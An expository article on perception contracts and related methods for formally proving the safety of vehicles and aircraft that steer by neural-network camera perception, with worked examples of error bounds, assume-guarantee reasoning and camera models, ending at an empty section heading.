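# Perception contracts and the formal specification of correct perception

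## Why correct perception is hard to specify

A perception contract states precisely how wrong a camera-based perception system can be while the vehicle that depends on it stays safe. The idea comes from formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove properties of hardware and software. Self-driving cars, drones and experimental aircraft use neural networks to turn camera images into a few numbers, such as the distance from the centre of the lane, which a more conventional control program uses to steer. Engineers have well-tried methods for proving properties of the control program, but for the network they lack even a formal statement of what to prove.

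*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify. The verifier reports whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the verifier typically provides a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. The method has worked well on circuits, device drivers and the protocols that keep processor caches consistent, where the property concerns quantities that the design defines. Seshia and colleagues also asked what the specification might be for a module that has to tell humans from other objects in traffic, but they had no answer.

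### Pixels and states

LaneNet, a widely cited lane-detection network, takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, or 393,216 numbers each. To prove that it "detects the lane correctly", someone would have to write a formula over those numbers stating that whenever the image shows a lane whose centre is a given distance to the left, the network outputs that distance. It is hard to define which images show such a lane, because paint fades, wet asphalt reflects, and the shadow of a guard rail looks much like a line. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues remarked that thresholds on pixel intensity may not capture what a lane is. Geng, Le and colleagues point out in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) that writing such a specification by hand is no easier than programming the task itself. Anyone who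 had the formula could run it as the detector and would not need the network. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) counts the missing specification as an advantage of neural networks, since it suits them to problems that nobody can specify in detail. The training data and the choice of architecture take the place of the specification.

The inputs are also hard to specify. A proof has to cover some set of images, and nobody can write down the set of images that a road camera might produce. Letting every pixel take any value in its range gives a set that is almost entirely noise, and *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) notes that static analysis has difficulty reaching any useful result over such a set.

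The requirement on the car, by contrast, can be written as a formula that does not refer to images. If the centre line of a straight lane lies along the horizontal axis, y is the car's sideways position and W is the width of the lane, then "the car stays in its lane" becomes |y| ≤ W/2. For automatic emergency braking, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, gives the formula G[AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ], which means that at all times, if the vehicle is moving, its distance to any object exceeds Δ. The 2016 paper had already recommended specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the learned component, on the principle that a problem that is too hard may be the wrong problem.

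Some researchers still specify correct perception in terms of images, but use something other than a logical formula to do so. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second network as the reference. For example, one trains a network to recognise stop signs, instead of describing their shapes, colours and positions in logic, and then proves statements about the two networks together. Such a proof is only as reliable as the second network, whose correctness has no specification either. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) use a simulator in place of the second network, and *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a function from scene configurations to images. Their proofs therefore cover the images that the simulator or function can produce.

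### What local robustness covers

Most of the research on verifying neural networks proves something else, local robustness: small changes to a given image leave the output as it was. Take a classifier F that gives each label i a score F(p)[i] for an image p, and suppose that i is the label with the highest score. In the form that Geng and colleagues use, the network is robust at p within ε if

for all p′ with ‖p − p′‖∞ ≤ ε and all j ≠ i: F(p′)[i] − F(p′)[j] > 0,

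where ‖p − p′‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel value. A verifier can check this because the formula needs no definition of a lane or a pedestrian. A proof rules out adversarial examples near p, meaning images that differ from p so little that a person would see no change, yet receive another label.

The proof establishes correctness only if the label at p is correct. If the network misclassifies p, the proof shows that it misclassifies all the neighbours in the same way. A network that returned "centred in the lane" for every image would be perfectly robust. Where a person has checked the label, the proof extends that judgement to a small box of images around p. How much such proofs guarantee then depends on how much of the world the boxes cover.

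Geng and colleagues found that certified neighbourhoods of training images covered 0% of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They show a test image of a 1 and the training image nearest to it. An adversarial example that the network classifies as an 8 lies at a distance of 0.2 from the training image, and the test image lies much farther away. A certified box around the training image must exclude the adversarial example, so it cannot reach the test image. They propose describing a class by a pattern of neurons that are active or inactive for most of its members, which covered up to 84% of the test images. But because the pattern comes from the network itself, it can only show that the network treats similar cases alike. The data is not a perfect reference either. Geng and colleagues give the example of a test image labelled 7 that falls under the verified pattern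 for 1.

Global robustness requires a network to give similar outputs for every pair of nearby images. If a classifier must give the same label to any two nearby images, it must give the same label to all images, because a long enough chain of tiny changes turns any image into any other. Requiring only similar numerical outputs avoids this, but the requirement still applies to images of noise as well as images of roads.

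Robustness also does not account for how the network's output affects the rest of the system. Seshia and colleagues observe that some misclassifications matter more than others, and that it is doubtful whether an adversarial attack is relevant while its effect on the surrounding system is unknown. A single misread frame may do no harm to a car that gets a good one a moment later, but a perfectly robust network with a steady error of half a metre can cause the car to cross the lane line.

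### The closed loop in symbols

To trace the effect of an error one needs the whole system on paper. Hsieh and colleagues model it in discrete time steps. The state x holds the position, heading and speed of the vehicle, and e stands for the conditions: light, road surface, type of lane marking. The camera produces an image s(x, e). The perception software h computes from it a percept z = h(s(x, e)), a short list of numbers. The controller g chooses an action u = g(z), and the motion model f gives the next state. Together:

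xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(s(xₜ, e)))).

This is a closed loop, since each action moves the vehicle and so changes the next image.

The ground truth is the value that the percept is meant to estimate. In the model, it is a simple function of the state, m*(x), often just some of the state's components. The vehicle on the road has no access to x, so it uses a camera to estimate m*(x).

Let U be the set of unsafe states, such as those with |y| > W/2. The system is safe, for a given set of starting states and a given range of conditions, if no run ever enters U. The usual way to prove safety is to find an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. This set R must contain all the starting states and no unsafe states, and f(x, g(m*(x))) must lie in R whenever x does. Since the first state is in R, every later state is too, so the system never reaches U.

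That argument assumes perfect perception, and every symbol in it is defined: f is a vehicle model, g is a program, and m* is a formula. The proof no longer works when h(s(x, e)) replaces m*(x). The network h is enormous, but all its weights are known, whereas the function s is unknown. Hsieh and colleagues point out that engineers may not know all the conditions that affect the image, that these conditions may change during a run, that their precise effect on the image is unknown, and that trying to prove anything mathematically about s therefore makes no sense.

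### Lane keeping and taxiing

Much of the research on this problem works with two systems. In the first a car keeps to its lane. LaneNet marks the pixels that belong to lane markings, further software fits curves to them and projects the curves into a bird's-eye view, and the result is a percept of two numbers: the offset d from the centre of the lane and the heading difference ψ between car and lane. A standard steering rule, the Stanley controller, sets the steering angle to

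δ = ψ + arctan(K·d / v),

where v is the forward speed and K a constant, and cuts the angle off at the steering limit. With θ for the car's heading, the motion model moves the car sideways by v·sin(θ + δ)·ΔT in a time step of length ΔT. For a straight lane along the horizontal axis the ground truth is d = −y and ψ = −θ, so a car to the left of the centre line steers right.

The second system is an aircraft on a taxiway. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network with 24 layers, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the cross-track error (the distance from the centre line in metres) and the heading error (the angle to that line in degrees). *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives two requirements from an industry partner. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, or it leaves the taxiway,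 and within 35 degrees of the line's direction, because it is difficult to manoeuvre beyond that angle. The network's outputs are scaled so that they always fall inside these limits, so they show an acceptable position even if the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

### A bound in place of correctness

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* illustrates the idea of a contract with a speedometer. A driver whose speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 miles per hour below the limit, since the true speed is at most 5 miles per hour above the reading. The driver does not need to know how the speedometer works or why it errs. But the guarantee fails if the speedometer is sometimes off by 7, and arithmetic cannot show whether it is.

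The lane-keeping equations give a small contract of the same kind. If the heading estimate is exact, the steering stays below its limit, and the offset estimate has an error η, so that d = −y + η, then the steering rule gives θ + δ = arctan(K(η − y)/v). The car therefore heads for the line y = η instead of y = 0. If the time steps are short enough to prevent overshooting (KΔT ≤ 1 is sufficient), the next y lies between the present y and η. So if the car starts in the lane and |η| never exceeds W/2, the centre of its front axle never leaves the lane, even if η changes abruptly between images. A full proof has the same form but must also account for heading errors, the steering limit and the width of the car.

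A single number for the permitted error is a crude contract, though. The car cannot move sideways by more than vΔT in one time step, so in the middle of a wide lane any offset estimate would leave it in the lane one step later. At the left edge, an estimate that sends it further left would take it out of the lane. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term, therefore lets the permitted error vary with the state, allowing more when the car is centred and aligned with the road than when it is at the edge or at an angle. The contract is a set of pairs of true value and estimate, chosen so that the controller, acting on the estimate, keeps the system inside its invariant.

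Write M(x) for the set of percepts that the contract allows in state x. Two separate claims then have to hold, and Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state them roughly as follows:

- Safety given the contract: for every x in R and every z in M(x), f(x, g(z)) lies in R.
- Conformance: for every x in R and every e in the chosen range of conditions, h(s(x, e)) lies in M(x).

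If both are true and the motion model is sound, induction over the time steps shows that the real system is safe. The first claim concerns only the controller and the motion model, not images, the network or the weather, and existing tools can prove it. The second contains s, so proving it would require an account of which images belong to which states, and Astorga and colleagues say that none exists. A smaller network or a faster verifier would not help, because the camera's view of the world would still be undefined. The remaining option is to test conformance on images with measured ground truth.

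Developers could always measure a network's accuracy on labelled images, but they could not say how accurate was accurate enough or which errors mattered. A perception contract uses the safety requirement to answer both questions, although the relation between images and the world still has no formula. Each labelled image can then be used to check definitively whether the network's output is inside or outside the contract's bounds. The resulting safety guarantee is conditional. Sayan Mitra, who leads a group at the University of Illinois and co-authored much of this work, explains in Quanta Magazine that safety follows if the network's output stays within the bounds, and that a statistical guarantee covers whether it does. Without that condition, the article's statement that his group "managed to prove the safety" of lane tracking for cars and landing systems for aircraft claims too much.

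### Older roots

Splitting a proof in this way is much older than neural perception. In assume-guarantee reasoning, one proves that a component M₁ has property P if everything around it satisfies an assumption A, then proves that the rest of the system, M₂, satisfies A, and concludes that the two together have P. By 2018, Seshia and colleagues had named the lack of such specifications for neural networks as an obstacle. They had derived constraints on a network's inputs from system-level requirements, but testers used these to decide where to look for failures, and they did not specify the network. Hsieh and colleagues credit an earlier white paper by Păsăreanu and co-authors with the idea of replacing perception components with abstractions or contracts.

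Păsăreanu and colleagues apply the rule directly to taxiing. M₁ is the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M₂ is the camera and the network. An algorithm adapted from their earlier work on conventional software computes the weakest assumption, which excludes no more of the network's behaviour than safety requires. They call formally checking M₂ against this assumption infeasible, but they extract requirements on single images from it. If the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres off on the positive side and turned by more than 11.66 degrees in the positive direction, the requirements allow the network to report this correctly. They also allow it to report the correct heading but place the aircraft within 2.7 metres of the centre line, or to report the correct distance but a roughly straight heading. The last two reports are wrong but acceptable, because the controller turns left in response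 to all three. Any other report makes it go straight on or turn right, and in their model either command takes the aircraft past one of its two limits.

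## Proofs that assume a bound on perception error

The lane-keeping contract and the taxiing requirements both rest on the assume-guarantee rule. In the notation of Păsăreanu and colleagues, ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ means that any system which contains M₁ and satisfies A also has the property P, so the rule reads

if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩,

where ∥ joins two components that run together and "true" is an assumption that every system satisfies. As before, M₁ is the controller with the vehicle's motion and M₂ the camera with the network. Researchers have written A as a set of allowed percepts for each state, as an automaton that accepts safe sequences of percepts, and as a plain limit on the size of the error.

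### The theorem

Hsieh and colleagues replace the camera and the network in the closed loop with M. The system can then go from x to f(x, g(z)) for any z in M(x), so it has many possible runs where the real system has one. Conformance now means that every percept the network can produce in state x lies in M(x). Safety given the contract means that no percept in M(x) makes the controller take the system out of the invariant R.

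Suppose M has both properties. R includes all the starting states, so the first state x₀ is in R. If xₜ is in R, then the percept zₜ = h(s(xₜ, e)) is in M(xₜ), because M contains the perception system. The next state xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(zₜ)) is then in R, because M preserves R. So every state of the run is in R, and the real system is safe.

The proof uses no probabilities and doesn't require errors at successive steps to be independent. It holds even if an opponent chooses the worst percept in M(x) every time. The conditions e may also change during a run, because containment holds for each e separately, although Hsieh and colleagues treat them as fixed. Percepts for states outside R don't matter because the system never reaches those states, so Miao and colleagues require containment only within R. The same proof covers a controller with memory, such as one that averages recent percepts, if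 the state x includes that memory.

Either property is easy to obtain alone. If M(x) is the set of all percepts, M contains every network, but the controller might receive any reading, so the safety proof usually fails. If M(x) contains only the true value m*(x), M preserves every set that is invariant under perfect perception, but no real network always outputs the true value. The largest M that preserves R allows every z for which f(x, g(z)) is in R, and every other contract that preserves R is contained in it. Astorga and colleagues point out that this largest contract may be too complex to express in any reasonable logic, so they look for simpler contracts within it.

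Their contracts refer only to the true value and the estimate. An estimate is therefore acceptable only if it is safe in every state of the invariant that has the same true value, whatever the speed or the grip of the road. This makes the contract stricter, but it also means that a test drive on a dry road can show whether the same estimates would have been good enough on a slippery one. The dry drive gives no evidence about the estimates the network would make on a wet road, however, because a wet road also looks different.

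Astorga and colleagues also define soundness for the motion model. From any given state, the model must have a move that matches whatever the real vehicle and its surroundings do next. It may also allow behavior that never occurs in reality. For instance, it can let the vehicle skid by any amount up to some limit, without describing how wet the road is. The proof then covers every surface on which skids stay within that limit.

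### A vehicle in one dimension

A small example gives the sets explicitly. A vehicle is y metres from the centre line and must keep |y| ≤ 2. At each step the controller moves it back by a fifth of the estimated offset y + η, where η is the perception error. A disturbance w of at most 0.1 m, such as wind, pushes it to either side. The next offset is

y − 0.2(y + η) + w = 0.8y − 0.2η + w.

Take the whole permitted range, |y| ≤ 2, as the invariant R. The vehicle stays in it for every possible w exactly when |0.8y − 0.2η| ≤ 1.9, which rearranges to

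4y − 9.5 ≤ η ≤ 4y + 9.5.

| True offset y | Tolerated error η | Tolerated reading y + η |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −9.5 to 9.5 m | −9.5 to 9.5 m |
| 1 m | −5.5 to 13.5 m | −4.5 to 14.5 m |
| 2 m | −1.5 to 17.5 m | 0.5 to 19.5 m |

At the centre, the vehicle tolerates an error of 9.5 m in either direction, because the controller moves it by only a fifth of the error and there are 2 m to spare on each side. At the edge, the tolerance depends on the direction of the error. If the estimate is too small by more than 1.5 m, the controller moves the vehicle back by less than 0.1 m, and the disturbance can push it over the limit. An overestimate brings the vehicle back faster, and only one of more than 17.5 m could send it past the opposite limit.

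A single bound for all states must be tight enough for the worst state, so the loosest one possible is |η| ≤ 1.5 m. A network that is sometimes wrong by 3 m, but only near the centre line, violates this bound but still satisfies the contract that varies with the state. If software limits all readings to 2 m either side of the centre, every possible reading is safe while the vehicle is within 1.5 m of the centre, so the network's accuracy affects safety only in the outermost half metre on each side.

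The tolerance also depends on the choice of invariant. To keep the vehicle within r metres instead of 2, a single bound on the error has to satisfy 0.8r + 0.2|η| + 0.1 ≤ r, or |η| ≤ r − 0.5. An invariant of 1 m therefore leaves 0.5 m for perception errors, and one of 0.5 m leaves no room for them, because the disturbance alone can push the vehicle that far. Astorga and colleagues found an extreme case, in which the invariant required a car to move closer to the centre line at every step. Very close to the line, even an extremely accurate network may estimate that the car is on the wrong side, so no network could satisfy a contract based on that invariant. They relaxed the invariant so that it applies only when the car is far enough from the line.

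The contract also depends on the controller, so a team that retunes the steering has to work out the contract again even if the network stays the same. If the controller corrects half of the estimated offset at each step instead of a fifth, the best single bound rises from 1.5 to 1.8 m, but the tolerance at the centre drops from 9.5 to 3.8 m. If it corrects only a twentieth, the vehicle tolerates no underestimate at the edge.

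### The weakest assumption for taxiing

In the one-dimensional example, a line of algebra gives the largest contract. For the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues use an algorithm. They divide the aircraft's position into three ranges (near the centre line, more than 2.7 metres to the left, and more than 2.7 metres to the right) and its heading into three more (roughly straight, turned left by more than about 11.7 degrees, and turned right by more than that). This gives nine possible situations, and the network can report any of them. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. In the motion model, an aircraft that points straight and turns left moves one range to the left and then points left, and a right turn straightens it again. The aircraft breaks a limit if it moves beyond the outermost range or turns further in the direction it already points.

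The algorithm starts with a network that may report anything in any situation. It builds a graph in which each arrow is labelled with either a true situation or a report, and some paths end in an error state. It then works backwards from that state. If an arrow into the error state is a step that the network doesn't control, such as an update of the aircraft's true position, no report can prevent the error any more, so the algorithm marks the state before it as an error too. It stops at arrows labelled with a report, because a different report would have avoided the error, and the assumption forbids the bad one. The algorithm then merges states that can't be told apart by the labels, counts a merged state as an error if any of its members is one, and permits all sequences that the controller and aircraft can never produce.

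The resulting automaton accepts exactly the safe sequences of situations and reports. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this assumption the weakest because they prove that the whole system is safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy it. A contract that preserves a chosen invariant is sufficient for safety, but the system can still be safe when a network violates the contract, for instance because a larger invariant would also have worked.

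A second algorithm uses this automaton to derive requirements on single images, and a network that meets all of them also satisfies the assumption. One requirement covers an aircraft that is 2.7 to 8 metres to the right of the centre line (the positive side in the model) and points roughly straight ahead. The network may then give any report that makes the controller go straight or turn left. It may even place the aircraft on the left side of the taxiway if it also reports a heading of more than 11.66 degrees towards the centre line. It may not place the aircraft on the left pointing straight or further left, or near the centre line pointing left, because the controller would respond to these reports with a right turn. For an aircraft that is near the centre line and points straight, the automaton allows all nine reports, so perception matters least there, as in the one-dimensional example.

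During operation, nobody knows the true situation, so an automaton that needs it as input cannot serve as a monitor. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute another assumption from the network's outputs alone. Because it uses less information, this assumption is at least as strict as the first, and for some systems it would rule out every sequence of outputs. For taxiing, it exists and is small. With three distance ranges, it has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 ranges, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709 in the model, and computing it took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

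These sizes suggest how the monitor works. The 101 distance ranges and three headings give 303 situations, but the aircraft can never reach two of them: the leftmost range while pointing right, and the rightmost while pointing left. That leaves 301, just as nine situations minus two leave 7. The monitor can track the aircraft's situation by dead reckoning because the model starts the aircraft straight on the centre line and contains no randomness, so the reports determine the commands and the commands determine the motion. The monitor then rejects any report that would cause a dangerous command in that situation. If the model included gusts or slipping tyres, the monitor would have to track several possible situations at once and reject more reports.

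When a report breaks the assumption, the system aborts and the aircraft stops. PRISM, a program that analyses models with random steps, confirmed that the aircraft model with this monitor never breaks either limit. It also computed how often the monitor would intervene, using error frequencies measured on taxiway images. For both networks compared, the probability of at least one intervention tends to 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate network. If the chance of an intervention is one in a thousand at each step, for example, a run of a thousand steps has a 63% chance of at least one. Within the model, these interventions are not false alarms, because the motion is deterministic and the rejected report would have taken the aircraft past a limit.

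### Controllers designed around an error bound

Control engineers have also estimated the network's errors from data and designed the controller to suit them, rather than starting with a controller and working out which errors it tolerates. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) does this for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the control action and a disturbance. The paper assumes that the designer knows exactly how the system moves but not how the camera turns a state into an image.

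Training images show the network's error only at the states where someone took them. To say anything about the states in between, they assume that the error changes gradually. If x is within a distance r of a training state x_d, then

‖η(x)‖ ≤ ‖η(x_d)‖ + S·‖x − x_d‖,

where S limits the slope of the error. With S = 0.5, for example, the error grows by at most half a metre for every metre that the vehicle moves away from the training state.

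This bound holds only near the data, and the vehicle stays near the data only if the errors are small. To break the circle, Dean, Matni and colleagues use a second inequality:

largest deviation from the data ≤ D + G × largest perception error.

D is the distance that the vehicle would stray with perfect perception, and G is the factor by which the closed loop amplifies perception errors. If R₀ is the largest error at the training states, then combining the two inequalities gives

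largest deviation ≤ (D + G·R₀) / (1 − G·S), provided that G·S < 1.

The deviation must also stay within r, or the assumption about the slope no longer applies. This gives the condition G ≤ (1 − D/r) / (S + R₀/r), which the designer adds to the optimisation that selects the controller. A steeper error, a larger training error or a more ambitious route requires a controller that responds less strongly to the network's output. Such a controller tracks less precisely, because no controller can make the effects of disturbances and perception errors both arbitrarily small.

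In the one-dimensional example, D is 0.5 m and G is 1. Suppose all the training images come from the centre line, with errors of up to 0.1 m, and S = 0.5. The deviation is then at most (0.5 + 0.1)/(1 − 0.5) = 1.2 m, if the vehicle starts within that distance. With S = 0.7 the limit is 2 m, the whole permitted range. With S = 1 there is no limit. For example, a network that reports "centred" for every image makes no error on the centre line and an error of −y elsewhere, so the error has a slope of magnitude 1. The controller then makes no corrections, and the disturbances add up.

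Dean, Matni and colleagues show that some of the caution for which robust control is criticized is unavoidable. For a class of systems, they construct an error function with slope S that keeps the vehicle from settling at its target if G is 1/S or more.

The slope S still has to be estimated. The proposed method is to collect a second set of images, densely spaced around each training state, and take the steepest slope between the training state and its neighbours. Because the true maximum may lie between samples, the method adds a margin that shrinks as the samples get closer together. The margin depends on a further smoothness constant of the error function, which the images do not determine either. Dense sampling also requires many more images with each added state variable. A grid with ten points along each dimension has ten points for one state variable and ten thousand for four.

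Dean, Matni and colleagues tested the method on synthetic images of a blurry white circle and on dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. In CARLA they used both a convolutional network with about 30,000 training images and a program that locates the camera by matching visual features against a stored map. In every case the measured error grew with distance from the training data roughly as the slope assumption requires. Over 200 runs, the robust controllers kept the system near the data. Standard controllers that treated the network as an ordinary noisy sensor drove the system away from the data, where both perception and control failed. The feature-matching program may well break the smoothness assumption, because a failed match can make its error jump. They observed no such failures under the robust controller, which is encouraging, but their theorem does not cover this result.

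Other designs use a different form of bound but keep the circular argument. In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020), the error stays below a constant as long as the vehicle stays within a given region, and the design problem requires the vehicle to stay there. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) treats the error as noise that is smaller near the training data, and keeps both the estimation error and the deviation from the plan within preset bounds.

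### Barrier functions that allow for error

Most vehicles are not linear. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend the idea to a wide range of nonlinear systems. A control barrier function B is at least zero in the safe set and negative outside it. A controller keeps the vehicle safe if it always ensures that

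rate of change of B ≥ −α(B),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the safe set B may fall quickly. On the boundary B is zero, so it may not fall at all.

For the systems in question the rate of change has the form p(x) + q(x)·u. The term p(x) comes from the vehicle's own motion and q(x)·u from the control action u. With a camera the controller has only an estimate x̂, which lies within ε of the true state. Suppose that p, q and α(B) change by at most L_p, L_q and L_α per unit of distance. Using x̂ in place of x can then misjudge the condition by at most ε(L_p + L_α + L_q‖u‖), so the controller subtracts that amount:

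p(x̂) + q(x̂)·u − ε(L_p + L_α + L_q‖u‖) ≥ −α(B(x̂)).

B is a measurement-robust barrier function if, for every estimate that can occur in the safe set, some action strictly satisfies this condition. Dean, Taylor and colleagues prove that a suitably smooth controller that always satisfies the condition keeps the true state in the safe set. The amount subtracted grows with the size of u, because a large action chosen for the wrong state can do more harm than a small one. The condition is convex in u, so a computer can efficiently find the permitted action closest to the ordinary controller's output.

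The same inequality can serve as a specification for the network. A suitable action exists everywhere if the error at each safe state x stays below

ε̄(x) = max{ ‖q(x)‖ / (2L_q), (p(x) + α(B(x))) / (2(L_p + L_α)) }.

Only one of the two terms has to be large. The first is large when the control action strongly affects B at that state, and the second is large when the vehicle's own motion is already safe by a wide margin. The second term contains α(B(x)), which grows with B, so here too the tolerance tends to be greater deep inside the safe set than at its edge.

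Dean, Taylor and colleagues then work out how much data this requires. Let n(x) be the number of training images taken within a distance γ of state x. They assume that the error is at most Lγ + σ/√n(x), where L reflects how quickly the error can change between states and σ how noisy the labels are. The error then stays below the tolerance if ε̄(x) exceeds Lγ and

n(x) > (σ / (ε̄(x) − Lγ))².

For instance, with σ = 1 and Lγ = 0.1, a state with a tolerance of 0.5 needs seven images nearby, and one with a tolerance of 0.2 needs more than a hundred. Developers should therefore gather most of their images where the vehicle tolerates the least error, which may not be where it spends most of its time. The error formula matches a known high-probability result for one class of regression methods. For neural networks it is a simplification, and Dean, Taylor and colleagues note that machine learning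 research mostly studies average errors, whereas safety requires a bound at every point.

Their test used a simulated balancing Segway viewed through a fixed virtual camera. A regression program learned to estimate the Segway's position and pitch from 800 labelled images. A standard barrier-function controller let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust one, with ε = 0.2, kept it inside from the same starting point. But the largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly more than the controller assumed, so the theorem does not strictly cover this demonstration. They also estimated the constants L_p, L_q and L_α from the slopes between neighbouring grid points, which can miss steeper slopes in between. And because the constraint sometimes has no solution, engineers often let the controller violate it with a penalty, which removes the strict guarantee.

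*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) examines what happens as the error grows, and derives two error thresholds for a related kind of barrier function. The system never leaves the original safe set if the error is at or below the first threshold, but between the two thresholds this guarantee applies to a different set instead. Very large values of the parameters that make the controller more robust also make the control action fluctuate drastically in response to tiny changes in the state.

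### What the smoothness assumptions leave out

The papers by Dean, Matni and colleagues and by Dean, Taylor and colleagues both treat the image as a function of the vehicle's state alone, which holds the conditions e fixed in the closed-loop equation. Smoothness then extends an error bound from one position on the road to the next, but not from a clear afternoon to a foggy morning, unless the training data cover both and the error varies gradually between them. Dean, Matni and colleagues note that many of their results carry over to image noise, such as random pixel noise or partly hidden scenes, if its effect on the network's output is bounded. Whether a given kind of weather meets this condition again depends on the images it produces.

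*ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses this problem for images unlike the training data, and describes the guarantee of measurement-robust barrier functions as covering static, bounded errors. *VISION-SLS* (2026) uses a learned error bound to design the controller, then measures how often the bound holds. In one experiment, with 1,096 training images taken in varying light, the error stayed within the bound for 99.8% of the samples along the trajectory. That is a good result for a network, but the safety theorem requires 100%. A rare large error need not cause an accident, as the one-dimensional example shows, but a single bound for all states provides no way to distinguish harmless violations from dangerous ones.

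*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) accurately says that perception contracts "assume a bound" on the accuracy of the estimate. The bound is exact for a given motion model, but the proof does not establish whether a particular camera and network stay within it. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their definition of containment that they cannot guarantee that the M they construct satisfies the definition.

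## Proofs that use a model of the camera

Some researchers replace the unknown camera function s with a model ŝ that they can write down. The closed loop then becomes

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(ŝ(xₜ, ℓₜ)))),

where ℓ is a short list of numbers that stands for everything besides the state that affects the image. Every part of this system has a definition, so a verifier can analyse the camera model, the network and the controller together. Nobody has to assume a bound on the perception error, because the analysis covers the network's output for every image that ŝ can produce. The proof doesn't establish that the real camera produces the same images.

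### Drawing a runway with a neural network

Landing suits this approach because runways have simple, standard shapes. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, describe a runway as two parallel lines, 3,000 metres long and 40 metres apart. They use the standard pinhole camera model, in which a point's place in the image depends on its sideways and vertical offsets from the camera, each divided by its distance ahead.

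That division is a problem because Santa Cruz and Shoukry's verifier handles networks of ReLU neurons, which output max{a, 0} for an input a, and such networks can compute only piecewise linear functions. They therefore replace the aircraft's state coordinates (altitude, distance and pitch) with the image positions of the two ends of a runway line, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), together with ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃. The aircraft's state can be recovered from these numbers.

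A pixel has the value 1 if the runway line crosses one of its four edges, and 0 otherwise. To test an edge, the model computes four weighted sums of the ζ values. The line crosses the edge if the first two sums have opposite signs and the last two do as well. ReLU neurons can compare signs, since a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and |a| = max{a, 0} + max{−a, 0}. The model is therefore a neural network whose weights come from geometry instead of training.

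The camera model needs 68 neurons per pixel for each runway line, or 17,408 per line for a 16-by-16-pixel image. At LaneNet's resolution it would need almost 9 million per line, which is why the images are so small. They are black and white because the model records only whether a line passes through a pixel. Shades of grey would also require modelling light and surfaces.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry joined this network to a landing controller with two layers of 128 neurons. They divided the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes and modelled how the aircraft can move between them. From this they computed how far the command anywhere in a cube can differ from the command at its centre while the aircraft stays safe. A verifier then checked whether the joined network stayed within that limit, taking an average of 76 seconds per cube. The controller passed, but it only had to keep the aircraft out of one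 unsafe combination of position and pitch for two seconds, in 20 steps of a tenth of a second. The model also leaves out image noise, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry list as a limitation.

### An error bound from geometry

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the method to flat objects made of polygons, such as road signs and runway markings, in images of 640 by 480 pixels. The largest layer of the camera model has 6.1 million nodes for a sign with nine corners and 47.3 million for runway markings with 76 corners.

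They use this model to train a network that estimates the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the object. They then test the network on a grid of poses and derive a bound for the poses in between:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + L₂·√n + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that give the same image. L₁ bounds how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ bounds how fast the estimate changes with the image. Up to n pixels may differ from the ideal image, in any pattern. A large object in front of the sign or a change in the overall lighting can alter more than n pixels.

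The control designs in the previous section assume an error bound, whereas Santa Cruz and colleagues derive theirs from the object's shape and the camera's specifications. They don't prove that a closed loop is safe, though, and their derivation has two weaknesses. They estimate δ from sampled poses, so the true value may be larger. The theorem also requires L₁ to be finite, which strictly requires a smoothed version of the camera model, because a pixel in a binary image can flip after an arbitrarily small movement.

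They also compared the model with real images of a sign from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness. Software had converted these images to black and white. The sign's corners were up to about 3 pixels from the positions the model predicted. This error affects the noise allowance because moving a 100-pixel edge sideways by 3 pixels changes about 300 pixels, which adds roughly 17·L₂ to the bound.

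Habeeb, Prabhakar and colleagues also use camera geometry in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) and in a later paper on interval images. Santa Cruz and colleagues describe work of this kind as either dividing a three-dimensional scene into regions within which the image stays the same, or computing interval images, which give each pixel a range of values. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), Cai, Fan and Bak accept that geometric models represent the camera accurately but consider them unsuitable for complex scenes.

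### Learned image generators

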